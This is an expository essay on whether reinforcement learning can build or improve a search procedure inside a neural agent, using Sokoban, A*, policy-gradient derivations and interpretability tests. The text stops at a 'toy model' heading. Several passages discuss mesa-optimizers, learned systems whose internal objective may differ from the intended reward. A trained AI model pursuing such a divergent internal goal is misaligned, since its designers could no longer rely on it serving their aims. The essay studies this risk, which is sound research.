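# Can reinforcement learning improve an agent's search algorithm, or only its heuristics?

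## The question and the background it needs

Reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical score, called the reward. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that behaviour that earned a high reward becomes more likely. In most current work, a neural network chooses the agent's actions. Its designers do not write the rules it uses to choose, and finding out what those rules are afterwards takes considerable investigation.

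The puzzle game Sokoban gives a small example of the difficulty. The player moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right, on a grid of walls and floor squares. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond it is free. The player can push only one box at a time and cannot pull boxes. The puzzle is solved when every box is on a target square.

Suppose an agent faces a level with two boxes. A passage one square wide leads out of the starting room, turns a right angle and opens into a second room. One target is in the bend, and the other is in the second room, near the box that belongs on it. If the agent pushes the nearer box straight into the bend, it collects a reward at once, but the box then has walls on two adjoining sides and can never be moved again. The box also blocks the passage, so the agent can't reach the second box. To solve the level, the agent has to walk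 through the bend, push the far box onto its target, come back, and then push the nearer box into the bend.

Now suppose the agent happens to find the right order. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke et al., 2024) uses a typical reward scheme: −0.1 for each step, +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing it off again, and +10 for finishing the level. The right order brings far more reward than the wrong one, so training strengthens whatever in the network produced it.

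The network may have learned a rule of thumb, such as "leave a target in a bend until last". It would then do better on levels with bends and no better on the rest. Or the network may contain a general procedure that follows a line of play internally, finds that it ends behind a sealed passage, and tries another line. The reward may have improved that procedure a little, so that it looks further ahead or drops hopeless lines sooner. The agent should then also improve on levels that look nothing like this one. An observer would see the same moves on this level in either case.

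Training may teach an agent what to do in particular kinds of position, or it may make the agent better at working out any position. The question is whether standard reinforcement learning can build and improve a search algorithm, which generates options and compares their consequences, or whether it can only add heuristics, which suggest or score a move without working out its consequences. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) investigated nearly the same question in a Sokoban agent that behaved as if it planned. They wanted to know whether it was planning or whether complicated learned heuristics only made it look that way.

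The answer affects how far we should expect an agent's skill to extend beyond its training. It also matters for safety. Taufeeque and colleagues cite the worry about "mesa-optimizers", AI systems that have learned to pursue goals through internal reasoning. A network that searches must rank its options by some standard, and that standard may differ from the reward its designers intended.

### Why Sokoban is a test of planning

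In Sokoban, unlike in many puzzles, some mistakes cannot be undone. *PACE* (2026), which deals with the timing of an agent's decisions in long tasks, contrasts it with the sliding-tile puzzle, where a player can always undo a bad move. A Sokoban box in a corner stays there, as do two boxes side by side against a wall. If these boxes are not on targets, the level is lost, though the player may need many more moves to notice. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026), which tests planners built on language models, calls such positions trap states. An agent that considers only the next reward will enter them.

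Memorising levels does not help an agent much either, because researchers can generate as many as they like by computer. Taufeeque and colleagues train their agent on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes on a ten-by-ten grid whose outer squares are all wall. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, chose Sokoban and similar domains because an agent cannot simply memorise which action goes with which picture when nearly every picture is new.

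Culberson's *Sokoban is PSPACE-complete* (1997) shows how to build a computer with a finite memory tape out of Sokoban corridors and boxes, so that the level has a solution exactly when the computer halts and accepts its input. "PSPACE-complete" means that a program can solve any level using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the board, and that every other problem solvable within such a memory limit can be translated efficiently into a Sokoban level. A fast method for all of Sokoban would therefore give a fast method for all of those problems. Most computer scientists doubt that one exists, and if they are right, no rule of thumb that is quick to compute can be correct on every board.

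A high score at Sokoban is a reason to suspect that an agent plans, but other evidence is needed to show that it does. The theorem concerns boards of unlimited size, while these agents play on small ones, where conventional solvers often do well. People can also play well without much search. *AI planning in the imagination* (2023) notes that skilled human players rely mostly on heuristics.

### Agent, episode, policy, return

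In reinforcement learning, the agent observes the environment (here, the board), takes an action, and receives a reward and a new observation. This repeats until the end of the episode, which in Sokoban is one attempt at one level.

The agent's policy is its rule of behaviour. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes it as a mapping from states to actions. More precisely, for the agents discussed here, the policy maps everything the agent has observed so far to a probability for each possible action. In a given position, the policy might assign 70 per cent to "up" and divide the rest among the other three directions. The agent draws its move from those probabilities, so it sometimes makes a less likely move.

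Reward is what the agent gets at a single step. The return is the total reward from a given step to the end of the episode, and researchers usually discount it so that rewards further in the future count for less. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines the goal of learning as a policy with the highest expected return. Pushing the near box into the bend gives an immediate reward of 1 but a poor return, because only step penalties follow. Walking past the box gives an immediate reward of −0.1 but leads to a finished level and a higher return.

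Many agents also keep a running estimate, called the value, of the return they can expect from the current position. It resembles a Sokoban player's sense of how good a position is. The estimate can come from a quick assessment of the board or a long internal calculation, and the number alone is not enough to tell which.

### Networks, hidden states and ticks

A neural network is a calculation done in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the output to the next layer. The weights are the network's parameters. The Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues study has about 1.29 million parameters, tiny by current standards. The numbers that pass through the layers while the network runs are its activations.

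Training changes the network's parameters by gradient descent. The learning algorithm uses a loss, which measures how badly the network is doing. For each parameter, it calculates how much a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. It then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this process many times. When the aim is to raise the expected return, the algorithm uses the same method but moves the parameters in the direction that increases the return.

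In the agents discussed here, the parameters stay fixed while the agent plays a level, so any search during play has to happen in the activations. Training directly changes only the parameters. These agents have no separate search code for training to edit, so if reinforcement learning improves a search procedure, it does so by changing weights that happen to shape that procedure.

The simplest kind of neural network passes each input through its layers once and retains nothing from it. A recurrent network has a memory because it keeps a set of activations, called its hidden state, from one time step to the next and feeds them back in with the new observation. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes agents in general this way. An agent holds an internal state, uses it to choose an action, and updates it when the next observation arrives.

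A recurrent network usually makes one internal pass per action. Guez and colleagues let theirs make several passes, called ticks. Each tick applies the same layers with the same parameters, starting from the previous tick's hidden state. With three layers and three ticks, the signal goes through nine layers of computation before the agent acts. An experimenter can add more computation with thinking steps, in which the agent repeatedly receives the same observation while the environment ignores its actions.

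Ticks matter because search is repetitive. A search program repeats one operation (extend this line by a move, check it, extend it again) and must store its partial results as it goes. A recurrent network can do both, so it is capable of search, though training may or may not produce it.

### Model-free and model-based agents

In reinforcement learning, a model is a component that predicts what the environment will do next. A model-based agent uses such a model. For example, MuZero, a game-playing agent from DeepMind, learns a model and selects its moves by running a planning algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, on it. We know that MuZero searches because its programmers wrote the search algorithm. A model-free agent, as the term is used here, has no explicit model and no built-in planner.

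The label "model-free" describes what engineers built and what they trained it to do, not what the network learned to compute. A large recurrent network could in principle develop something that works like a model inside its hidden state. Abram Demski's essay *The Credit Assignment Problem* points out that even ordinary model-free learning involves a good deal of prediction. In actor-critic learning, which trains a policy (the actor) together with a value estimate (the critic), the critic learns to predict future reward, even though nothing trains the agent to predict the next observation.

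Model-free agents are therefore the natural place to look for an answer. If one of them searches, training put the search there.

### Two halves of credit assignment

An agent receives a single large reward for finishing a level, after perhaps forty moves and millions of small calculations, and it must learn which of them deserve credit. *The Credit Assignment Problem* defines the general task as turning feedback into improvements to a strategy made of interacting pieces. For a neural network that learns from reward, the task has two parts.

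Temporal credit assignment is the problem of working out which of the agent's earlier actions led to a later reward. Pignatelli and colleagues trace it to Marvin Minsky, who in 1961 described how each success depends on a vast number of internal decisions. In the level with the bend, the decisive action was to walk past the near box. That action earned no reward at the time, and the reward came dozens of steps later, some of which may have been unnecessary. The learning algorithm has to use many episodes to distinguish the actions that helped from those that merely came before a win.

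Structural credit assignment is the problem of assigning credit or blame for a network's output, such as an agent's action, to the nodes inside the network (Gupta, Mihucz and colleagues, 2021, *Structural Credit Assignment in Neural Networks using Reinforcement Learning*). The standard solution is backpropagation, which works backwards from the output, layer by layer, to calculate how much each weight contributed. Gradient descent uses these calculations to determine the direction in which to adjust each weight.

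Older attempts show how such a scheme can fail. In the 1970s John Holland began work on "classifier systems", in which small rules passed reward back along a chain to the rules that had helped them. *The Credit Assignment Problem* reports that some rules became parasites, accumulating reward by triggering useful rules while contributing nothing themselves. Backpropagation also passes credit backwards, but it has a sound mathematical basis.

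For recurrent networks, the temporal and spatial problems of credit assignment partly merge. An engineer can unroll the network, treating its successive passes as extra layers, and run backpropagation through all of them. *Time-Scaling Is What Agents Need Now* (2026) describes how this method, backpropagation through time, lets a present error adjust what the network did several steps ago. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) describes it as reducing the temporal problem to the spatial one, which is assigning credit across a network's depth. But the reduction covers only the network's own passes. In the standard model-free set-up, backpropagation does not run through the puzzle itself, from the finished level back through forty pushes and steps, so the algorithm has to rely on returns for that part.

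The learning algorithm uses the return to judge how well a move worked out, but the return doesn't indicate whether a heuristic or a search produced the move.

### Tools for looking inside a network

Behaviour alone can mislead, so researchers also examine the network's activations, most often with a probe, a small classifier that they train to detect a concept in them. Bush and colleagues, for example, train probes to predict for each square of the board whether the agent will push a box off it later in the episode, and in which direction. Their probes are linear, so they do little more than weight the activations and add them up. A more powerful probe might solve the puzzle by itself, and then its success would not be evidence about the network. Bush and colleagues also train probes on the raw board for comparison.

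A probe can accurately read information from a network's activations even if no later part of the network uses it. Taufeeque and colleagues stress this point, following an argument by Li and colleagues. Similarly, a car's speedometer shows its speed, but bending the needle will not slow the car down. This matters in Sokoban because an agent that ran purely on rules of thumb would still behave in regular ways, and a probe might pick up traces of that regularity that look like a plan.

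The remedy is causal intervention, which means changing something inside the network and checking whether its behaviour changes as predicted. If a probe predicts "this box will go up", the experimenter edits the activations until it predicts "left", then watches where the box goes. Ablation and activation patching are also common. In ablation, the experimenter disables a component, for instance by setting its output to zero or to its average, and observes which abilities suffer. In activation patching, the experimenter runs the network on two different inputs, copies some activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the behaviour changes to match the copied activations.

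Interventions also need care. A crude edit can disrupt the whole network, in which case a drop in performance shows only that something broke. If changing the apparent plan redirects the box, the network evidently acts on that plan, but it may have produced the plan in a single step, by recognising a familiar pattern, without comparing it with another.

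## What separates a search algorithm from a heuristic

A search algorithm is a procedure that generates candidate actions or plans, evaluates them and returns a good one. The same steps work on any problem of the right kind. A heuristic is a quick estimate or rule that suggests or scores an action without working out its consequences. In a box-pushing puzzle, one heuristic is "Don't push a box into a corner unless the corner is a target", and another is a formula that estimates how many pushes a level still needs.

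Most practical search programs use heuristics to decide where to look, so an agent could easily have both a search algorithm and heuristics. Reinforcement learning might then improve the heuristics, change the algorithm that uses them, or both. These changes are easier to see in a handwritten program.

### The parts of A*

A* (pronounced "A star") is a standard algorithm for finding a shortest route from a start to a goal. In Sokoban, the stops along the route are positions of the whole board, and each push leads from one position to another. (The player's steps between pushes cost nothing in this version.) A* keeps a list, called the frontier, of positions that it has generated but not yet explored. For each position n it records g(n), the number of pushes so far, and calculates h(n), the heuristic's estimate of the number still needed. Their sum,

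f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

estimates the length of a whole solution that passes through n. The algorithm then repeats a loop:

1. Take the position with the lowest f off the frontier.
2. Check whether it is a solved level (the goal test). If it is, trace the route back to the start and return it.
3. If it isn't, expand it, which means generating every position that one more push can reach.
4. Work out g, h and f for each new position. Discard any that the search has already reached by a route at least as short, and put the rest on the frontier.

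Suppose A* is searching the level with the bend and first follows a sequence of pushes that puts the near box into the bend. The sequence ends in a position with no pushes left, so expanding that position adds nothing to the frontier. The frontier still holds positions in which the near box has not moved, so A* expands one of those next and needs no separate instruction to backtrack.

The heuristic is a function that the loop calls in step 4. A simple one adds up the distance from each box to its nearest target, counted in squares across and up or down, and ignores walls and other boxes. Each push moves one box by one square, so this estimate is never too high. With such a heuristic, A* always returns a shortest solution if the level has one. In the level with the bend, the heuristic gives the sealed passage a good score because one box is on a target and the other is close to one, and only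 running the loop reveals that the position is hopeless.

A* runs the same loop whatever the values of h. If h were always exactly right, A* would go almost straight to a solution, whereas if h were zero everywhere, it would explore every position one push away, then every position two pushes away, and so on. The table below lists what training could improve in this kind of search.

| Part | What it settles | An example of an improvement |
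|---|---|---|
| Direction | Whether to work forward from the start, backward from the goal, or both | Start at both ends and stop where the lines meet |
| Expansion order | Which position to explore next | Follow promising lines first |
| Depth | How many moves ahead to look | Look further when a mistake would be permanent |
| Pruning | Which lines to drop unexplored | Drop any line with a box stuck off target |
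| Backup | How findings deep in a line change the score of its first move | Score a move by its best continuation, not its average one |
| Stopping | When to stop and act | Stop early if one move is clearly best |
| Heuristic | How good a position looks before any exploring | Allow for detours around walls |

Every row but the last belongs to the procedure. Search control means the decisions made during a search about what to expand next, how deep to go and when to stop.

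A more accurate h changes the order in which A* explores positions, even though the rule "take the lowest f" stays the same. A better exploration order therefore isn't enough to show that an agent's procedure has changed.

### How much each change saves

If every position allows three pushes and the shortest solution is 12 pushes long, a forward search with no heuristic has to consider up to 3¹² = 531,441 sequences of pushes. Each sequence ends at a leaf, a position at the far end of the search tree.

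A heuristic good enough to rule out one push in three reduces the effective branching factor from 3 to 2, and the number of leaves drops to 2¹² = 4,096. Without the heuristic, a search from both ends at once has to go only six pushes deep on each side, for a total of 2 × 3⁶ = 1,458 leaves. With both changes, the total is 2 × 2⁶ = 128.

| Search | Depth 4 | Depth 12 | Depth 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, no heuristic | 81 | 531,441 | 282,429,536,481 |
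| Forward, with heuristic | 16 | 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| From both ends, no heuristic | 18 | 1,458 | 1,062,882 |
| From both ends, with heuristic | 8 | 128 | 8,192 |

The heuristic lowers the base of the power, and searching from both ends halves the exponent. The two save about the same amount of work on short problems, but in this example searching from both ends saves far more on long ones. A better heuristic could match that saving at depth 12 by cutting the effective branching factor to about 1.84, which would also leave roughly 1,458 leaves. So we can't tell which part improved from efficiency on problems of one size.

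The sums assume that the branching factor is constant in both directions, that no position turns up twice, and that detecting when the two halves of the search meet takes little computation. Two-way search also needs a known goal to start from and a way to work backwards. Sokoban mostly meets these last two conditions. The targets are visible, though the player's final square is not fixed, and a program can find earlier positions by simulating pulls, even though the player can only push boxes. Chess is much less suitable, because a game can end in a vast number of different checkmates and the opponent's moves affect which one is reached. Bush and colleagues describe two-way search as especially efficient where it applies, and their Sokoban agent appears to use something like it.

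### Selection, control and the space between

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* draws a related distinction between two kinds of optimisation. A selection process can try an option, get feedback on how good it is, and try another, and only its final output counts. A* is a selection process, since exploring a bad option uses only computing time. A control process gets a single path through the world, and every step counts. Demski's main example is a heat-seeking missile, which has to correct its course using its sensors and can't fly the route again. He doesn't formally define the two and thinks of them as clusters of examples.

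An agent playing Sokoban is a control process from the outside, because it can't take back a push, but it may or may not run a selection process inside. Chess programs play each game once, but they select each move by examining many possible continuations. Demski regards using selection inside a controller this way as the best way we know of to build very powerful controllers.

Selection can also involve control, because a good search has to choose which option to evaluate next. *Selection vs Control* treats this choice as a control problem because each evaluation uses processing power that the search can't recover. Better search control might therefore be a better rule of thumb about where to look. That rule is still part of the search procedure, because the search uses it to choose which computation to run, while an ordinary heuristic scores moves or positions in the game.

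The distinction bears on the worry about mesa-optimizers. "Risks from Learned Optimization", which introduced the term, counts a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally for options that score well on an objective represented inside it. This excludes controllers, which steer towards a goal without searching, and Demski doubts that it should. He later called trained systems of the two kinds mesa-searchers and mesa-controllers. A mesa-searcher seems more dangerous to him in one respect, since it could model the world explicitly and make elaborate plans, but a mesa-controller that adapts well to new situations might be dangerous too.

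Ivan Vendrov, who argues that training tends not to favour search, treats "search-like" as a matter of degree. A program is more search-like, he says, the more it lists possible actions and evaluates their consequences, and less so the more directly it turns inputs into actions. Depth-first search, which follows one line to its end before trying the next, is near the search-like extreme, and a thermostat is near the other. Vendrov would not call a network very search-like if it ran five steps of optimisation internally but training had already given it an excellent starting point, because the five steps would contribute little to the result. He also observes that a perfectly efficient search would never consider a bad option, which would make it indistinguishable from ideal control. A* with a perfect heuristic comes close to this.

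Bush and colleagues break decision-time planning down into conditions that researchers can check experimentally in a trained agent: the agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and use them to choose its present action. A plan is a sequence of possible future actions. Earlier definitions required an explicit model of the environment, which would have ruled out model-free agents from the start. This definition requires only that the agent predict consequences in some way.

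This criterion is a little looser than the definition of search, because an agent could meet it by forming a single plan, predicting that it will work and following it, without ever considering an alternative. To say that the agent searches, we would also want evidence that it generates other plans when the first one looks bad.

### Hard cases

A thermostat compares a room's temperature with a target and switches the heating on or off. It usually reaches the target, but it doesn't plan or consider alternatives, so it meets none of these definitions.

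A lookup table is harder to classify. Suppose someone runs A* on a million Sokoban levels and stores the best push for every position along the way. A program that reads the table will play those levels exactly as A* would, but it does no searching while it plays, because A* already did the search to build the table. A test can tell the two apart only by using positions outside the table.

A chess network can learn to recognize a fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once, by its shape. If a knight attacks the king and the queen, the king has to get out of check, and the knight takes the queen next turn. The network could detect any empty square that is a knight's move from both pieces and recommend moving the knight there. This is a heuristic because the network need not represent the king's escape or the capture that follows, even though they are the reason the move works. It will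 fail when a pawn guards the square. Training might add a condition for guarded squares, then another for knights that can't move without exposing their own king. Each condition checks one more consequence, and with enough of them the detector would amount to a short search that covers only forks.

Engineers can also train a network of fixed depth to copy the moves of a search program, so that it gives similar answers in one pass. Beren's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* distinguishes a direct optimiser, which computes the best option, at least approximately, each time it faces a problem, from an amortised optimiser, which, like this network, evaluates a function it learned beforehand. The post describes these as two ends of a spectrum, with people somewhere in between.

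The copy belongs near the amortised end if it has learned only patterns. But it might perform a real search a few moves deep, with its early layers generating moves, its middle layers simulating what follows and its last layers comparing the results. If each layer performs one step, a network with twenty layers can't perform twenty-one steps in sequence, however much time it has. Each layer usually has its own weights too, so training would have to learn the same step separately for every layer, whereas a recurrent network could learn it once and repeat it.

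### Agents that learned to learn

Some recurrent agents have clearly learned a reusable procedure, and the dispute is over whether to call it search. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained recurrent networks with a policy gradient, which changes the policy's parameters to make actions followed by high return more likely. Each episode presented a new task from the same family. Each network received its last action and reward as inputs, and the researchers cleared its hidden state between episodes. After training, they froze the weights and tested the networks on new tasks.

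In the simplest family, the network chose 100 times between the two arms of a slot machine, each with its own unknown probability of paying out. After 20,000 training episodes, with their weights frozen, the networks lost less reward to poor choices than two standard hand-written methods, UCB and Thompson sampling, but more than Gittins indices, the optimal method. These results are averages over the best five of 100 training runs. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the inputs, performance fell to chance.

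Because the weights could not change, the learning within an episode must have taken place in the hidden state. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes the result as a slow, model-free learning process that produces a fast learner. In later experiments, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) set the learning rate for the weights at 0.00005. The frozen network adjusted its choices at a rate orders of magnitude higher, and that rate rose when the payouts became more volatile.

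Reinforcement learning can therefore build a procedure that runs in a network's activations and works on tasks that are new to the network. Such a procedure is more than a fixed list of responses to familiar situations, but it doesn't necessarily generate options and compare their consequences.

Either planning or a fixed rule could explain the network's behavior in one of the 2016 experiments. In each episode, the network had five turns to choose among eleven arms. One of the first ten arms gave a reward of 5 and the others gave 1. The eleventh gave at most 1, but the exact amount revealed which arm gave 5. The network learned to pull the eleventh arm first, although its expected reward was only 0.55, compared with 1.4 for a random choice among the others. It then pulled the best arm for the rest of the episode. A planner would do the same, but so would an agent with the rule "pull arm eleven,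 then pull the arm it indicates". The network could have learned this rule because arm eleven played the same role in every training episode.

#### The two-step task

Neuroscientists designed the two-step task to distinguish planning from habit in people and animals. In the version that Wang and colleagues used, the agent first chooses between actions A and B. Action A leads to state X with probability 0.75 and to state Y otherwise, and action B does the reverse. One state gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The state that is more likely to give a reward changes at random from episode to episode.

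The telling trials are those in which a reward follows a rare transition. Suppose the agent begins an episode with A, happens to land in Y, and gets a reward. Simple habit learning strengthens whatever action came before the reward, so the agent becomes more likely to choose A again. An agent that uses the structure of the task should switch. The reward makes it 90 per cent likely that Y is the rich state, so the chance of a reward in Y is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the chance in X is 0.18. Then:

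- choosing B gives 0.75 × 0.82 + 0.25 × 0.18 = 0.66
- choosing A gives 0.25 × 0.82 + 0.75 × 0.18 = 0.34

Researchers measure how often an agent repeats its first choice after each combination of transition and outcome. Like a planner, the trained network tended to repeat its choice after a reward that followed a common transition and to switch after a reward that followed a rare one. Model-free training had produced behaviour that neuroscientists usually interpret as evidence of a model.

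Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, had already shown how agents without forward planning could produce the same pattern. One of their simulated agents uses the last trial as a cue and learns separate action values for each combination of outcome and state, which gives it rules such as "after a reward in Y, choose B". Another estimates which state is currently rich and has a fixed choice for each possibility. Both earn more than a simple habit learner, so training on reward would favour them. Wang and colleagues cite this work and wrote in 2016 that they suspect their own network operates this way.

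The design of the task makes the evidence harder to interpret. In the original version, where common transitions happen 70 per cent of the time and the chances of reward drift between 0.25 and 0.75, planning gains almost nothing. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, a planner won a reward on 55.7 per cent of trials and a simple habit learner on 55.8 per cent. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found no advantage for planning in simulations. In a more predictable version, the planner won on 64.9 per cent of trials and the habit learner on 59.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues also modified the task to make planning worthwhile. But predictability can also make the analysis misleading. In Akam and colleagues' simplified version, even the habit learner appears to take transitions into account, because the actions it already favours before a trial are correlated with what happens during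 the trial.

The 2018 paper makes a stronger case. Wang and colleagues looked at how the network's choices depended on each of the last five trials and found a pattern like that of rats in an earlier experiment. They write that this pattern rules out an alternative model-free mechanism. They also examined the network's reward prediction errors, the differences between expected and actual reward. In the one network they analysed this way, a model-based learner's predictions explained 89 per cent of the variation in these errors, while a model-free learner's explained practically none.

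This is good evidence that the network's expectations reflect the structure of the task, but weaker evidence that the network searches. A rule that uses only the last trial would struggle to produce the five-trial pattern, but an agent that tracks which state is rich also draws on several past trials. Akam and colleagues found that such an agent behaves very similarly to a planner. If training fitted a value estimate to that agent's hidden state, the estimate could also reflect the transitions without any planning.

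*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a later version of the task that blocks these shortcuts by occasionally reversing the transitions, so that A starts leading mostly to Y. The rule "after a reward in Y, choose B" then stops working, but an agent with an up-to-date model can still plan. However, a network trained on many reversals could in principle track which state is rich and which way the transitions run, and store a response for each of the four combinations.

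Some AI safety researchers objected that these agents' results should surprise nobody. An agent can't do well on an unfamiliar slot machine without using its past rewards, so any successful training will produce an agent that seems to learn. The objection is sound as far as search is concerned. Good behaviour shows that the network computes a good answer somehow, not that it searches for one, and with two actions and two states there are few answers to store. Demski's distinction supports the same conclusion. He counts the slot-machine problem as control, because the agent receives the result of each pull and can't treat it as a trial run.

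Agents trained on more varied tasks would be less able to rely on stored answers. Wang and colleagues mention earlier work in which recurrent networks trained on random mazes learned to approximate dynamic programming, which computes the value of each location from the values of its neighbours. They expected agents like theirs to learn procedures in a "grey area" between model-free and model-based.

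### Tests that could tell the two apart

Sokoban has many positions and long solutions, so there is more to search than in the two-step task. The several tests below check whether an agent searches. To show that training improved the search, researchers would also have to compare the agent at different stages of training and find, for example, that it explored fewer positions later on while its scores for individual positions stayed the same.

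One test is to give the agent thinking steps, which are extra passes through its network before it acts. An agent that searches can use them to explore more sequences of moves, so it should solve more levels, with the largest gains on levels that need long plans. A lookup table would not improve, but heuristics in a recurrent network might. The layers in these Sokoban agents are convolutional, meaning each one combines the activations for a square with those for the squares around it. Information about a blocked corridor may therefore need several passes to cross the board. Once it arrived, a simple rule would give a better answer than before, without comparing alternatives.

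Researchers can also test the agent on larger problems than those it trained on. A procedure that repeats one step should still work on levels with more boxes or longer solutions, given enough time and memory, whereas memorised solutions should not. But heuristics can also carry over to larger levels. "Keep boxes out of corners" is as true on a large board as on a small one, and a level with six boxes may amount to three easy levels side by side. A harder test would use levels where the familiar local patterns all suggest the wrong push and the agent can find the right one only by looking many moves ahead. Failure would not rule out search, since the agent's hidden state may be too small to hold the search a level requires.

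A third test is to edit the agent's apparent plan and check whether the agent carries out the edited version. If it does, it meets the last of Bush and colleagues' conditions, that plans guide action. Heuristics could meet that condition too. One heuristic could write "this box goes left" into the hidden state, and another could read it and move the player to the correct side of the box.

A more demanding test would edit something the plan depends on. The experimenter could make the network register a wall across the planned route and see whether it drops that route and finds another. A set of heuristics could also pass this test if it included a rule for blocked routes. But the rule would have to find open routes on boards the agent had never seen, with walls in places where they never appeared during training. It is hard to say how such a rule would differ from a search.

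## How a policy gradient assigns credit to internal computation

The agent is rewarded for what happens on the board, but its search takes place inside the network. To see whether reinforcement learning can improve that search, we need to trace how the reward from a finished level changes the weights that perform it.

### Deriving the gradient

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method. Let θ stand for all the network's parameters and τ for a complete episode, with its observations, actions and rewards. Because the agent draws its moves at random, many episodes are possible. The expected return J is the average of their returns R(τ), weighted by their probabilities:

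J(θ) = Σ P(τ) R(τ), summed over all episodes τ.

Changing the parameters doesn't change the return of any particular episode, only how likely that episode is. The gradient of J, written ∇J, is therefore the sum of ∇P(τ) R(τ). No agent could go through every possible episode to compute it, but a fact from calculus turns the sum into an average that the agent can estimate by playing. The derivative of log P is the derivative of P divided by P, so ∇P(τ) = P(τ) ∇log P(τ), and

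∇J = E[ R(τ) ∇log P(τ) ],

where E means the average over the episodes that the current policy produces.

P(τ) is a long product. For each step, it contains the probability π(aₜ | hₜ) that the policy gave to the action aₜ, where hₜ is the history of everything the agent had observed and done by then, and the probability that the environment responded as it did. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms then drop out of the gradient, because they don't depend on θ:

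∇J = E[ R(τ) Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | hₜ) ].

The learning algorithm doesn't need to know the rules of the puzzle. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015) point out in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* that the rules and rewards can even be discontinuous, as in Sokoban, where a box is either on a target or not.

Two refinements make the estimate less noisy. A move can't affect rewards that came before it, so the algorithm can replace the return of the whole episode with Gₜ, the return from step t onwards. It can also subtract a baseline bₜ, a figure for the return to expect at that point:

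∇J = E[ Σₜ (Gₜ − bₜ) ∇log π(aₜ | hₜ) ].

Neither refinement changes the average. For a given history, the average of ∇log π over the possible actions is Σ π(a) ∇log π(a), which equals Σ ∇π(a). The probabilities always add up to 1, so this is the gradient of a constant, which is zero. Multiplying it by an earlier reward, or by any baseline that doesn't depend on the action, still gives zero. (To keep the algebra short, this version leaves out discounting.)

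The factor ∇log π(aₜ | hₜ) is the direction to move the parameters to make the chosen action more likely. Suppose the network's last layer scores each of the four moves and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities, with 0.7 for "up" and 0.1 for each of the others. If the agent goes up, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the score for "up" is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If it goes left, the derivative with respect to the score for "left" is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. An unlikely move gets a larger adjustment when the agent makes it, but the agent makes it less often.

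The factor Gₜ − bₜ determines whether the update moves in that direction or the opposite one, and how far. Under the reward scheme described earlier, solving the level with the bend in 40 steps gives a return of 2 + 10 − 4 = 8, and solving it in 60 steps gives 6. Without a baseline, training makes the moves in both episodes more likely, whereas with a baseline of 7 it makes the moves in the quicker episode more likely and those in the slower one less likely. Williams found that a baseline that adapts to recent rewards can greatly speed up learning, although his theorem holds for any permissible baseline. In language-model training, the baseline is often the average reward of several attempts at the same problem.

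An actor-critic method uses the critic's value estimate V(hₜ) as the baseline. It can also replace Gₜ with the next reward plus the critic's new estimate, so that credit can be computed before the episode ends. When the agent walks past the near box, it gets a reward of −0.1. If this move raises the critic's estimate from 3 to 5, its credit is −0.1 + 5 − 3 = 1.9. This credit is less noisy than credit based on the full return, but it's biased if the critic is wrong.

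The critic may also shape the agent's internal computation directly. If the actor and critic share recurrent layers, training the critic also changes those layers, which could develop a computation that predicts dead ends because it improves value estimates. However, Al-Hafez, Zhao and colleagues (2023) report in *Time-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Stateful Policies* that many researchers give the actor and critic separate recurrent networks because this performs considerably better in some methods.

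### From the move to the weights

The policy gradient formula multiplies the gradient of a log-probability by the return, which is a single number. All the formula's information about the network's internals is in that gradient, which backpropagation computes.

Suppose the network makes three ticks before a move, using the same weights each time, and let zₖ stand for its hidden state after tick k. After the third tick, the last layer turns the hidden state into scores for the four moves. For any weight θᵢ in the recurrent layers,

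∂log π / ∂θᵢ = Σₖ (∂log π / ∂zₖ) × (∂zₖ / ∂θᵢ, counting only the use of θᵢ in tick k).

The term ∂log π / ∂zₖ measures how much the log-probability of the chosen move would change if the hidden state after tick k were slightly different, including the effect on all later ticks. The other term measures how much the weight affects that hidden state. The weight's total credit is the sum over the ticks.

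Williams proved that this summing is correct. Unrolling the network turns one weight into many equal copies, and the derivative of the expected reward with respect to the original weight is the sum of the derivatives with respect to the copies. With three ticks per step, the network uses each recurrent weight 120 times in a 40-step episode, and every use that affected a later move adds to that weight's gradient.

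In a Sokoban network, one weight might set how strongly the information "this corridor is blocked" spreads from a square to its neighbours at each tick, which is part of a procedure for working out consequences. Another might set how strongly the network avoids pushing boxes into bends, which is a heuristic. When the agent walks past the near box and goes on to win, the learning algorithm multiplies the same number, Gₜ − bₜ, by each weight's effect on the log-probability of that move. The formula has no term for the kind of computation a weight belongs to, so the algorithm strengthens the spread of information if doing so would have made a good move more likely, just as it would strengthen a useful heuristic.

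So reinforcement learning can, in principle, improve a search. But the formula doesn't favour search, and it rewards a search only through its effect on the probabilities of moves. If a change let the network find the same push with the same confidence after considering half as many positions, it would earn no credit. Greater efficiency earns credit only when it alters what the agent does, for example because the network would otherwise have run out of ticks before reaching the answer.

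### A toy model

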